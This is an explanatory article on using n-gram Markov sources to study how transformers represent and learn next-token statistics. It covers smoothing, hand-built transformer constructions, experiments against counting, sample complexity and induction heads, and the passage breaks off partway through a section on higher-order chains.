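# N-gram models as a toy setting for understanding large language models, and what they leave out

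## What is an n-gram model, and why study large language models with one?

An n-gram model is a statistical model that predicts the next word in a text from a fixed number of preceding words. When n is 3, it uses only the last two words. N-gram models were the standard tool for predicting text for several decades, until neural networks replaced them. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the same job with billions of adjustable numbers and far longer contexts. Nobody knows what the best possible prediction for ordinary text would be, so it is hard to say how far these networks fall short of it or what they have learned. Researchers therefore use n-gram models to generate artificial text from probabilities they chose themselves. They train a small network of the modern type on this text and compare its predictions with those probabilities.

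### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Next-token prediction sounds like a narrow task, but it also settles the probability of whole texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

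P(w1, w2, …, wT) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wT | w1, …, wT−1)

The rule is exact and involves no assumption about language, but it needs some care about where texts end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin that, if it lands heads on the first toss, lands heads forever after. The endless sequence of heads then has probability one half, so the probabilities of the finite sequences add up to only one half. Experiments with artificial text mostly cut every sequence at a fixed length, which avoids the problem.

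Language models are usually scored by their cross-entropy loss. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on a text is the average over all positions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if it gave 1/8, and infinite if it gave zero.

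Even a perfect model has a loss above zero if the text contains any chance. Suppose that "cat" follows "the" with probability 2/3 and "mat" follows it with probability 1/3. A model with exactly these probabilities still pays 0.918 bits on average for the word after "the". That number is the entropy of the choice. A model that rates the two words as equally likely pays 1 bit. The difference of 0.082 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities m lie from the true probabilities p:

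cross-entropy(p, m) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The entropy of the source is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, and the loss can never fall below the entropy.

### Counting words

The chain rule requires the probability of a token given all the text before it, but most long contexts occur only once. An n-gram model avoids this problem by keeping only the last n−1 tokens of the context. A unigram model (n = 1) uses no context, a bigram model (n = 2) uses one token, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. In mathematics, a random sequence whose next symbol depends only on the last k symbols is called a Markov chain of order k. An n-gram model is therefore a Markov chain of order n−1, because n also counts the predicted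 token.

We estimate such a model by counting. The estimated probability of a word after a given context is the number of times the word follows that context in the text, divided by the number of times any word follows that context. In the text "the cat sat on the mat the cat ate", the word "the" occurs three times, twice before "cat" and once before "mat", so the bigram estimates after "the" are 2/3 for "cat" and 1/3 for "mat". No other bigram model gives the observed text a higher probability than the one estimated this way.

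The full list of such probabilities, with one row for every context, is the model's transition table. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the table has V^(n−1) rows, and this growth is the main practical limit on n. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in Shakespeare's works, drawn from a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows 844 million possible bigrams and about 7 × 10^17 possible 4-grams, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. A 4-gram model of Shakespeare therefore tends to reproduce his text. It has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one of the sentences it generated comes directly from *King John*.

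Longer contexts improve prediction when there is enough text. Jurafsky and Martin report the perplexity of models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per word, or the number of equally likely words that would give the same loss. It was 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram model and 109 for the trigram model. These correspond to losses of about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word, so the first word of context reduced the loss far more than the second.

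### When the count is zero

The phrase "the cat on the mat" is ordinary English, but "cat on" never occurs in the nine-word text above. The bigram model therefore gives "on" probability zero after "cat", so the whole phrase has probability zero and the loss is infinite. Any finite text has gaps of this kind. Smoothing means adjusting the counts so that unseen continuations get a sensible share of the probability.

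One classical remedy adds a constant k to every count:

P(word | context) = (count of context and word + k) / (count of context + kV)

The other mixes in shorter contexts. For a bigram model it takes a weighted average of the bigram estimate and the plain frequency of the word, with weights that add up to 1. For the word after "the" in the cat text, where V is 6, the two remedies give these figures:

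| Next word | Count after "the" | Unsmoothed | Add 1 | 0.8 × bigram + 0.2 × unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| mat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| sat, on, ate (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding 1 gives four ninths of the probability to words that never followed "the". The effect is also large in bigger collections. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of 9,332 restaurant queries, adding 1 to every count cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. A smaller constant distorts the probabilities less, but they say it still works badly for real language. Mixing is better because well-attested words keep most of their probability. However, in the table it makes "the the" three times as likely as "the sat", merely because "the" is a common word. Later methods refined the treatment of shorter contexts, and one of them, modified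 Kneser–Ney smoothing, became the standard baseline around 2000.

### From Pushkin to speech recognition

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published the first analysis of this kind in 1913. He classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and found that a vowel came next about 13% of the time after a vowel and about 66% of the time after a consonant, so the letters were not independent. According to Link's *Traces of the Mouth*, Markov had been extending probability theory to dependent events since 1906 and wanted data to check his theorems against; he had little interest in Pushkin. As a control, he wrote the text into a table row by row and read it out by columns, which destroyed the dependence between neighbouring letters.

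Claude Shannon used the chains to generate text. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated any source of messages as a random process and approximated English with a series of "artificial languages", each using longer contexts than the last. He generated text from word bigrams without a table. He opened a book at random and picked a word, then opened it somewhere else, read on until the same word turned up, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with that new word. The result begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", which is good English for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. He thought it would be interesting to go further, but the next stage took an enormous amount of labour. He also remarked that artificial languages are useful for constructing simple problems and examples, which is roughly how machine learning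 researchers use them now.

In the following decade the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Markov processes could not fully account for human grammar, and many linguists lost interest in statistical models until engineers revived them. Frederick Jelinek, who took over IBM's speech recognition group in 1972, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the group began with an artificial grammar rather than real English. This was a small network of states that emitted sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Because the group had set the probabilities itself, its language model was exactly right and it could calculate the difficulty of the task, a perplexity of about 7. (The IBM group coined both "perplexity" and "language model".) Only in "1978 (or so)" did the group move on to natural sentences, taken from IBM's internal correspondence, with a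 vocabulary of 5,000 words. No exact model existed for these, so the group settled on trigrams. It immediately ran into the zero-count problem, since the recogniser was bound to make an error on any trigram it rated as impossible, and addressed it with the mixture of trigram, bigram and unigram frequencies.

Trigrams proved hard to beat and were still the dominant language model in 2003, according to *Language Modelling*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on speech recognition. Neural networks eventually overcame two weaknesses that smoothing could not fix: the transition table grows exponentially with n, and counts for one word don't improve predictions for another word with a similar meaning.

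### What a transformer does

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network with no transition table. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and combines this with information about the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer contains attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

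For each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. It sets the weights by comparing a "query", a transformed version of the current position's embedding, with a "key", a different transformation of each candidate position's embedding. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. Makkuva's *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, a tutorial on how language models learn structured data, highlights two extreme cases: the head averages over the whole context when all the weights are equal, and copies from a single position when that position has all the weight. Both are useful for n-gram data. A trigram prediction depends on the current token and the one before it, so some part of the network has to fetch that earlier token, and a network that must estimate frequencies from its input needs something like an average.

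After the last layer, the transformer converts the list at each position into V probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts all the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, in small steps that lower the cross-entropy loss. The transformer isn't built to count pairs or triples of tokens, so if it predicts like a trigram model, it learned to do so during training.

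### A source with a known answer

When researchers train a model on text from a known n-gram source, they can calculate the best average score any predictor could reach. One of Shannon's artificial languages, a bigram model with three letters, is an example. A is followed by B with probability 4/5 or C with probability 1/5. B is followed by A or B, with probability 1/2 each. C is followed by A with probability 1/2, B with 2/5 or C with 1/10. The uncertainty about the next letter is 0.72 bits after A, 1 bit after B and 1.36 bits after C. In the long run, A makes up 9/27 of the text, B 16/27 and C 2/27. Weighting the three uncertainties by these shares gives an entropy of 0.93 bits per letter, and no predictor can do better on average. A transformer that scores 0.95 bits on new text from this source can therefore improve by only about 0.02 bits per letter.

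Seeing more than the previous n−1 symbols would not help a model predict text from an n-gram source. Shannon proved that conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given the symbols before it, never rises as more of those symbols are known, and that it approaches the entropy of the source. For an n-gram source, it reaches that value at exactly n−1 symbols. English has no such stopping point. In 1948, Shannon estimated that about half of written English is redundant, counting only structure over stretches of up to about eight letters. In 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he raised the estimate to roughly 75% and said it might be higher still over paragraphs and chapters. So when a large language model's loss on real text levels off, nobody can say how much of the remaining loss comes from the model's shortcomings and how much from real unpredictability.

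We can also compute the loss of simpler predictors. In the three-letter language, a uniform guess has a loss of 1.58 bits per letter, and a predictor that knows only the letter frequencies has a loss of 1.25. A network whose loss stays near 1.25 before dropping towards 0.93 has probably learned the frequencies first and the transitions afterwards. The loss alone cannot prove this, because different predictors can have the same loss, so researchers also measure the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each candidate predictor. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, did this with a Markov chain of order 12, whose twelve relevant positions they divided into three groups of unequal influence. During training, the transformer's predictions first approached those of a predictor that uses only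 the most influential group, then those of one that uses two groups, and finally settled on those of one that uses all three. Such partial predictors are called sub-n-grams, and no comparable list of intermediate predictors exists for ordinary text.

The experimenter can also set the difficulty. A bigram source with three tokens has three rows in its transition table, while a 4-gram source with ten tokens has a thousand. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) treat a bigram model as a random walk on a graph, with a node for each token and a directed edge for each permitted transition. One of their sources has 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges. They argue for reducing the complexity of training data step by step, from realistic text to something very simple, and watching what changes. Bigram sources also give them a baseline for learning speed. If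 one learns the table by counting transitions in D tokens, the expected loss is approximately E + B/D, where E is the entropy of the source and B is a constant that depends on vocabulary size. Doubling the data then halves the gap between the loss and E, and a transformer may do better or worse than that.

Makkuva calls such set-ups sandboxes and compares them with the simple predator–prey equations of biology, which are informative even though they leave out most of what happens in a forest. The comparison is fair but limited, because n-gram sources leave out long-range dependence. Jurafsky and Martin note that the next word in natural language can depend on events arbitrarily far back, whereas in an n-gram source it depends only on the previous n−1 words. A result on Markov data is therefore solid evidence about what transformers do with short-range statistics, but separate evidence is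 needed to show that the same holds for a model trained on real text.

### Three ways to use n-grams

Experiments with a fixed Markov chain draw all training sequences from a single transition table. The network can store this table in its weights during training, so it does not need to estimate anything from the current sequence. Barkeshli and colleagues and Yüksel and colleagues both use this setup, which is suited to studying what a transformer can represent and the order in which it learns the parts of a known pattern.

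With an in-context Markov chain, the experimenter draws a new transition table for every sequence, so memorising any one table is useless and the network has to estimate the current one from the tokens it has seen so far. The best possible prediction can again be computed if one knows how the tables were drawn. For a bigram source in which every possible row of probabilities is equally likely, the optimal predictor is exactly the add-one formula, applied to the counts within the sequence. The task is a small version of what large language models do when they pick up a pattern from a prompt, and it exercises induction heads, attention circuits that look up what followed earlier occurrences of the current context. Success on a fixed chain is no evidence of this ability, since a network can predict a fixed chain perfectly and still fail when the table changes.

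In the remaining use, researchers count n-grams in a real corpus instead of artificial text, and measure how closely a language model trained on real text agrees with the counts. Long contexts used to make this impractical, but the infini-gram project, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, computes n-gram probabilities of any length on demand, over corpora of 5 trillion tokens. Here the n-gram model only approximates the text, so the KL divergence between it and a network no longer measures the network's error. A large divergence may mean that the network has failed to learn a simple regularity, or that it has learned something about the language that the counts leave out.

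## Can a transformer represent and learn any fixed n-gram model?

For every fixed n-gram model, there is a transformer that stores the transition table in its weights and reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Training does not always find those weights, and in experiments transformers learned large tables of unrelated probabilities much worse than simple counting did.

### Tables inside the weights

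The simplest transformer has no layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), from Anthropic, analyses this case. The model converts each token into its embedding, and the embedding directly into scores for the next token. It has no attention heads, so its prediction depends only on the current token, and the best it can do is reproduce the bigram probabilities. If W_E is the matrix of embeddings and W_U the output matrix, the product W_U W_E is a V-by-V table with one column of scores for each current token. The softmax function turns a column into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

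The embedding size limits this table. With d numbers per embedding, every column is a weighted sum of the same d lists of scores, so the network can match every possible bigram table only if d is about as large as V. With 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers per embedding, the two matrices hold about 51 million numbers, while the full table has 2.5 billion entries.

Elhage and colleagues then added one layer of attention heads, without the feed-forward network that normally follows. Each head adds its own scores to the bigram scores. It can raise the score of a token C whenever the current token is B and A occurred somewhere earlier, a pattern they call a skip-trigram. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely, and "keep … at" makes "bay" more likely. The current word only sets how strongly the head attends to "keep", and the scores the head adds are otherwise the same in both cases. A head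 that has learned both phrases therefore also raises "bay" after "keep … in". Separate heads could handle the two phrases, but a large trigram table has far more combinations than a network has heads. To reproduce any trigram table, some part of the network has to respond to the pair of words as a unit, which the feed-forward network in an ordinary transformer can do.

### Building a trigram model by hand

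Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that assigns each possible text the same probability as the n-gram model does. The proof shows how to set the weights by hand. Its most direct version uses one layer with n−1 heads, or two heads for a trigram model.

Take the text "the cat sat on the mat the cat", and suppose that the trigram table gives "sat" and "ate" a probability of 1/2 each after "the cat". The network predicts the ninth word as follows:

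1. Head 1 puts all its attention on the current position, the eighth, and copies "cat". Head 2 puts all its attention on the seventh position and copies "the".
2. Each copy is a list of V numbers, with a 1 in the slot for that word and 0 everywhere else. The network joins the two lists end to end, so the positions of the two 1s identify both words and their order.
3. The feed-forward network has one unit for each of the V² possible contexts. The unit for "the cat" adds the entry for "the" from head 2 to the entry for "cat" from head 1, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. The outcome is 1 if both words match and 0 otherwise, so exactly one unit is active.
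4. The output matrix has one column per context, containing the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. The active unit selects the column for "the cat", and the softmax undoes the logarithms.

The output matrix is thus the transition table itself, written in logarithms, and all the earlier steps serve to find the right entry in it. (Impossible continuations need a score of minus infinity, and special start symbols fill the missing context at the beginning of a text.)

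Each head selects a position by comparing unit vectors. At position i, the query is the unit vector (√(1/i), √(1−1/i)). For head 2, the key at position j is the same vector with j+1 in place of i. The score is the inner product of query and key, which for unit vectors reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are identical. This happens at j = i−1, so head 2 attends to the previous position. Head 1 uses j instead of j+1 in its keys, so it attends to the current position.

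However, the correct position scores only slightly higher than the others. At the eighth word of the example, head 2 scores the seventh position at 1, the sixth at 0.9997 and the eighth at 0.9998. Ordinary attention passes the scores through a softmax, which here would give the correct position 12.7% of the weight, when an even split over eight words would give it 12.5%. A network could multiply the scores by a large factor to increase that weight, but the margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the position, to about one eight-millionth at position 100, so no single factor works for texts of every length.

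Svete and Cotterell therefore assume hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, even if the margin is narrow. They also prove the result for sparse attention, which can give some positions a weight of exactly zero and, unlike hard attention, works with ordinary training. That version needs position codes that grow without limit. They don't prove the result for softmax attention, which always gives every position some weight, but they conjecture that it can approximate models whose texts have a finite average length.

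### The cost, and two other constructions

The heads work with short lists, whose length is proportional to n times V, and each number in them needs only about log T bits for a text of length T. The final representation is much larger because it has one entry for every possible context, or V^(n−1) entries. For a trigram model with 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion entries. The theorem shows that attention can bring the right tokens together, but the construction takes no less space than writing down the whole table.

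No model design can represent arbitrary n-gram tables with far fewer parameters than a table has entries. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k parameters can match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most k/(V−1) contexts, where V is the vocabulary size. This is because each distribution has V−1 free probabilities, and the model needs at least one parameter for each. A transformer can be smaller than the table only if the table's rows have something in common.

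Svete and Cotterell give two more constructions that produce the same probabilities. The first uses n−1 layers with one head each. Each head attends to the previous position and copies what is stored there, so tokens move forward one position per layer, and after the last layer the current position holds the whole context. The second uses one layer with a single head that averages over the last n−1 tokens. To preserve the order of the tokens, which averaging would normally destroy, each token contributes a digit in a decimal place set by its position, and a deeper feed-forward network decodes the digits. The number of bits this second construction requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, which makes it impractical for long texts.

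Attention patterns alone therefore cannot show whether a network has learned an n-gram model. A trained network that predicts trigrams perfectly may have no head that attends two positions back, because it relays tokens through its layers instead. Finding such a head is also weak evidence, since later parts of the network may not use what it copies. Svete and Cotterell warn against interpreting single components for this reason, and they do not suggest that trained transformers use any of their three designs. Testing the predictions is safer. If the network has learned an n-gram model, its output should match the table, and changing a token more than n−1 positions back should not affect it.

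All these designs store one table permanently. A transformer that has to estimate a new table from each prompt needs a different mechanism. The 2025 paper *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are enough to do this for n-gram models of any order.

### Transformers against counting

Svete had already shown that suitable weights exist. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training finds them. The researchers generated random n-gram models, drew 50,000 training texts of about 40 symbols from each, and trained several kinds of predictor on them. They scored each predictor by its KL divergence from the true source on 30,000 other texts. The divergence is measured over a whole text, so a score of 40 is about one unit per symbol.

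In one group of sources, the experimenters filled the tables arbitrarily, drawing every row independently, with n equal to 2, 4 or 6 and a vocabulary of 8, 12 or 16 symbols. In the other group, the rows shared parameters. Each symbol had an embedding of 16 random numbers, and a fixed formula computed every row from the embeddings of the symbols in the context. With n = 6 and 16 symbols, an arbitrary table has 1,048,576 rows, whereas at most about 1,800 numbers determine a whole table with shared parameters. Because sources with shared parameters take little space, the experimenters could also build larger ones, with n up to 12 and up to 256 symbols.

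The transformers had between 500,000 and 4 million weights. They competed with classical counting and smoothing, and with a neural n-gram model, a small feed-forward network that receives the embeddings of exactly the last n−1 symbols. Lower scores are better:

| Table | n | Vocabulary | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 4 | 8 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Arbitrary | 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 11.0 |
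| Arbitrary | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 12 | 17.3 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared | 6 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Shared | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared | 8 | 64 | 25.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Shared | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

(The score of −1.0 is below zero only because the team estimated the divergence from a finite sample of texts.)

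On arbitrary bigram tables, all three methods scored close to zero. Counting did best at n = 4 and n = 6, usually by a wide margin. With shared parameters, the neural n-gram model did best throughout. The abstract's claim that transformers outperform methods designed for n-grams is only partly true. They clearly beat counting at n = 8 and n = 12, were roughly level with it or slightly behind on the smaller sources, and never beat the neural n-gram model on average. The other two methods also had an advantage because the experimenters gave them the correct value of n, while the transformer had to learn how far back to look.

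### Why shared parameters matter

In an arbitrary table, what follows one context carries no information about what follows any other, so a row can be learned only from examples of that row, which is how counting learns it. A transformer uses the same weights to predict what follows many contexts, so a training step that improves one row also changes others. These changes interfere with each other if the rows are unrelated, but if the rows follow a common formula, a step based on one context tends to improve the predictions for similar contexts, including some that never occurred in training.

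The amount of data explains much of the counting results. The training texts contain about 2 million symbols. For n = 6, that gives an average of 61 examples per row with an alphabet of 8 symbols, 8 with 12 symbols, and 2 with 16 symbols, and the counting score worsens from 3 to 50. Scarce data cannot explain the transformer's score of 67 with 8 symbols, since counting estimated the table well from the same texts.

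The transformer was not too small in that case either. By the capacity bound above, a table with 32,768 rows and 8 symbols plus an end marker needs about 262,000 weights, and even the smallest transformer had nearly twice as many. With 16 symbols, every transformer in the experiment was too small for the largest table, since a model with 4 million weights can match arbitrary distributions for at most about 250,000 contexts, a quarter of the rows. The failure on 8 symbols, however, must come from training. Each run made ten passes through the data, and more passes might have helped. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) shows that training can also stall at predictors that use too little context, though it studies tables that change with every sequence.

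The comparison between arbitrary and shared tables is imperfect, though. Counting cannot exploit shared parameters, yet at n = 6 with 16 symbols its score fell from 50.4 to 3.1 when the parameters were shared. This is likely because the formula gives the symbols very different scores, so that one or two symbols take nearly all the probability after each context. Such a source visits fewer contexts, which makes it easier for every method.

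Better evidence comes from sources that share parameters less. For these, Svete and colleagues gave each position in the context its own table of scores and added the scores up, so knowledge about one symbol did not carry over to another. At n = 12 with 256 symbols, the transformer's score rose from 34 to 118, and the neural n-gram model's rose from 11 to 45. In a linear regression on all the transformer results, the degree of sharing was the strongest predictor of the score, ahead of n and vocabulary size.

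More layers and more heads also helped, as the hand-built constructions suggest, and so did sparse attention. At n = 12 with 256 symbols and the full degree of sharing, replacing ordinary softmax attention with sparse attention lowered the score from 48 to 34. This fits the idea that a weight of exactly zero is useful for ignoring tokens outside the context. The team compared scores and did not examine the networks' internal circuits, so the results don't show that the trained networks arrived at Svete and Cotterell's designs.

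### How much text does it take?

The amount of text needed for counting grows exponentially with n, but theory suggests that a model with shared parameters can avoid this. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that chooses from a given family the model with the lowest loss on sequences from a Markov chain of order k. If the models' scores are bounded and do not change abruptly with the input, the error depends on how rich the family is and need not grow exponentially with k. The result does not help with arbitrary tables, because a family that contains all of them is exponentially large.

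Yüksel and Flammarion distinguish the error on the training sequences from the error on new ones. The training error falls at the best possible rate as the total number of tokens grows. The error on new sequences has an additional term that depends on mixing, the speed at which a chain's state becomes nearly independent of its starting state. Consider a two-symbol chain that switches symbols with probability 1/1000 at each step. A training sequence of 100 tokens will most likely be a single symbol repeated, which provides no information about sequences that start with the other symbol.

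Slow mixing does not always make prediction hard. In the two-symbol chain, repeating the last symbol is right 99.9% of the time, although 100 tokens are far too few to estimate the switching probability. The abstract of a talk at the Wharton School, *Next-Symbol Prediction Without Mixing*, makes the same point about chains that move "at a glacial speed". Han and Wu's *Next-symbol Prediction from Compression* develops this distinction between prediction and estimation into a theory that needs no assumption about mixing. In experiments on n-gram data, a low loss is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a network can score well on a slow chain without having learned the rare transitions.

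Because long contexts require so much data, a predictor that uses a shorter one may do better. When probabilities are estimated by counting and every context has occurred many times, estimation errors add roughly P/(2D) to the loss in natural-logarithm units, where P is the number of free probabilities in the table and D is the number of tokens. With 10 symbols, a trigram table has 900 free probabilities and a bigram table has 90. After 10,000 tokens, estimation errors add about 0.065 bits per token for the trigram table and 0.006 bits for the bigram table. The bigram predictor is therefore better whenever the extra token of context would lower the loss by less than about 0.06 bits if the probabilities were known exactly, even though the source is a trigram model. After a million tokens, this threshold drops to 0.0006 bits, and the trigram predictor is better in nearly every case.

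*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (Yüksel, Even and Flammarion, 2024) proves a related theorem for sequences of continuous measurements. Each state is a list of d numbers and a linear function of the previous p states, plus noise. The amount of data needed to recover the coefficients grows in proportion to p × d². Fitting only the coefficients for the most recent p′ states requires data in proportion to p′ × d², so using 5 states instead of 100 cuts the requirement by a factor of about 20. The theorem assumes that the influence of the past dies out, and it covers only the accuracy of the coefficients. Predictions still suffer from the omitted states, however much data there is.

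Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, examine how context length affects the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text. For N sequences of T tokens, they prove that the expected gap is at most

(2B(1 + 2ρ) + log V) × √(τ × I / (2NT))

Here ρ is the context length, B limits the size of the model's scores, τ grows as mixing gets slower, and I is the mutual information between the training text and the learned weights, which measures how strongly the weights depend on that text. With everything else fixed, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the context length and halves when the amount of data quadruples. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual gap may behave differently.

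In the experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the gap did widen with longer contexts, but the loss on new text also fell over a substantial range of context lengths. On a series of hourly measurements, context beyond about 24 hours brought no detectable improvement. Shortening the context is therefore worthwhile only when longer contexts stop lowering the loss on new text, even if the gap is wide.

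## How does a transformer estimate a new Markov chain from its prompt?

When each sequence has its own transition table, a transformer can estimate next-token probabilities by finding earlier occurrences of the current context in the sequence and calculating how often each token followed. Two attention layers are enough for a chain of any order. Trained networks also smooth the resulting frequencies, much as classical n-gram models do.

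### The best possible estimate

The best prediction depends on how the experimenter draws the tables. Most studies draw each row independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive constant α_m for each token m, and the density of a row p is proportional to

p1^(α1−1) × p2^(α2−1) × … × pV^(αV−1)

If all the constants equal 1, every possible row is equally likely. Smaller constants favour rows in which a few tokens take most of the probability.

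Suppose that token m has followed the current context N_m times so far. A row p gives these observations a probability proportional to p1^N1 × p2^N2 × … × pV^NV. By Bayes' rule, we multiply this by the density above. The exponents add up, so the updated distribution is again a Dirichlet distribution, now with constants N_m + α_m. Its mean is

P(m) = (N_m + α_m) / Σ_j (N_j + α_j)

This mean is also the best prediction under cross-entropy loss. The expected loss of a predictor that outputs probabilities q is the average of −Σ p_m log q_m over all rows p, weighted by their updated probability. That average equals the cross-entropy between the mean row and q, which is lowest when q is the mean row. The optimal predictor therefore adds a constant to each count and normalises. When every constant is 1, this is the add-one formula.

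In the sequence ABCABACBAB, drawn from a bigram source with three letters, B occurs three times before the final B, followed twice by A and once by C. For the next letter, plain counting gives A a probability of 2/3, C 1/3 and B zero. The optimal estimate is 1/2 for A, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for B. The letters that followed A or C don't affect this estimate, because the rows of the transition matrix are independent.

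### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues discovered a circuit that does most of this work in attention-only transformers with two layers, and named it the induction head. It consists of two attention heads in different layers. For the final B of ABCABACBAB, it works as follows:

1. At every position, the head in the first layer attends to the position before and copies the token there. The sixth position, which holds an A, now also contains the information that a B came before it.
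2. The head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, B, and its keys from the copied tokens. The query therefore matches the positions whose preceding token is B, which are the third, sixth and ninth.
3. The same head averages the tokens at the matching positions. These are C, A and A, so the output is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for C.

The copying step lets the second head attend directly to the tokens that followed earlier Bs. Without it, the head could find the earlier Bs but would have no access to the tokens after them.

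Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test that works on larger models. They gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and raises their predicted probability. Stored n-gram statistics do not help with random tokens, so a head can only pass by using the sequence itself. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Disabling the heads greatly reduced this ability in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

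Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on bigram sources with two or three states, drawing a new table for every sequence. The trained networks attended to the previous token in the first layer and to the successors of the current token in the second, and their loss approached that of the optimal predictor. (Strictly, the add-one formula is very slightly suboptimal in this experiment. The first token came from the chain's long-run distribution, so it carries a little information about the table, but the difference vanishes as the sequence grows.)

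A network trained on a limited set of tables can also memorise them instead of estimating anything. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, tested transformers on tables that were not used in training. They found that when the network and the training set each exceeded a certain size, the network estimated the transition probabilities from the sequence instead of memorising the training patterns.

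### Longer contexts

For a chain of order k, the second layer has to compare the last k tokens with the k tokens before each earlier position. The direct solution gives the first layer k copying heads, one for each distance. Each position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it, and a single head in the second layer attends to the positions where all k tokens match. In *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), Chen, Sheen and colleagues studied a more flexible version, in which a feed-forward network between the copying and the matching selects the earlier tokens that are most informative about the next one. They proved that training a simplified two-layer model leads to this arrangement.

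The number of copying heads looked like a serious limit at first, because real text has long-range dependencies and a network has few heads. Edelman and colleagues had reported that networks with a single head did no better than a bigram predictor on higher-order chains. When Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, trained for longer, however, two layers with one head each learned chains of order 4, and three layers with one head each learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried. Four constructions now show how much a network needs for order k:

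| Layers | Heads per layer | Other components | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k, then 1 | none | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| about log₂(k+1) + 1 | 1 | none | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 3 | 1 | feed-forward network, layer normalisation | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| 2 | 1 | feed-forward network, layer normalisation | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

All four assume position encodings that depend on the distance between two tokens. They reproduce the plain frequencies, without added constants, in the limit of very large attention weights. They show that suitable weights exist, but do not show that training finds them.

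The second construction gathers the context by doubling. After one layer, each position holds two tokens. In the next layer it fetches the pair stored two positions back and holds four, and so on until it holds k+1 tokens, when a last layer does the matching. (Rajaraman and colleagues state the total as log₂(k+1), rounded up, which seems to leave out the matching layer. For k = 7 that would be three layers, and their own lower bound for this type of network requires four.)

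The other two constructions pack the whole context into one weighted average. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the head in the first layer looks at the k preceding positions and gives each one three times the weight of the position after it. For k = 2, the previous token gets a weight of 1/4 and the one before it 3/4, so the average identifies both tokens and their order. Matching requires two such summaries. Each earlier position needs a summary of the tokens before it, while the current position needs one that includes the current token. Rajaraman and colleagues used a separate layer for each summary. The later paper computes the second from the first:

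1. The oldest of the k tokens always has more than two thirds of the total weight, so the feed-forward network can identify it with a simple threshold.
2. The network subtracts that token and adds the current one, which shifts the summary forward by one position.
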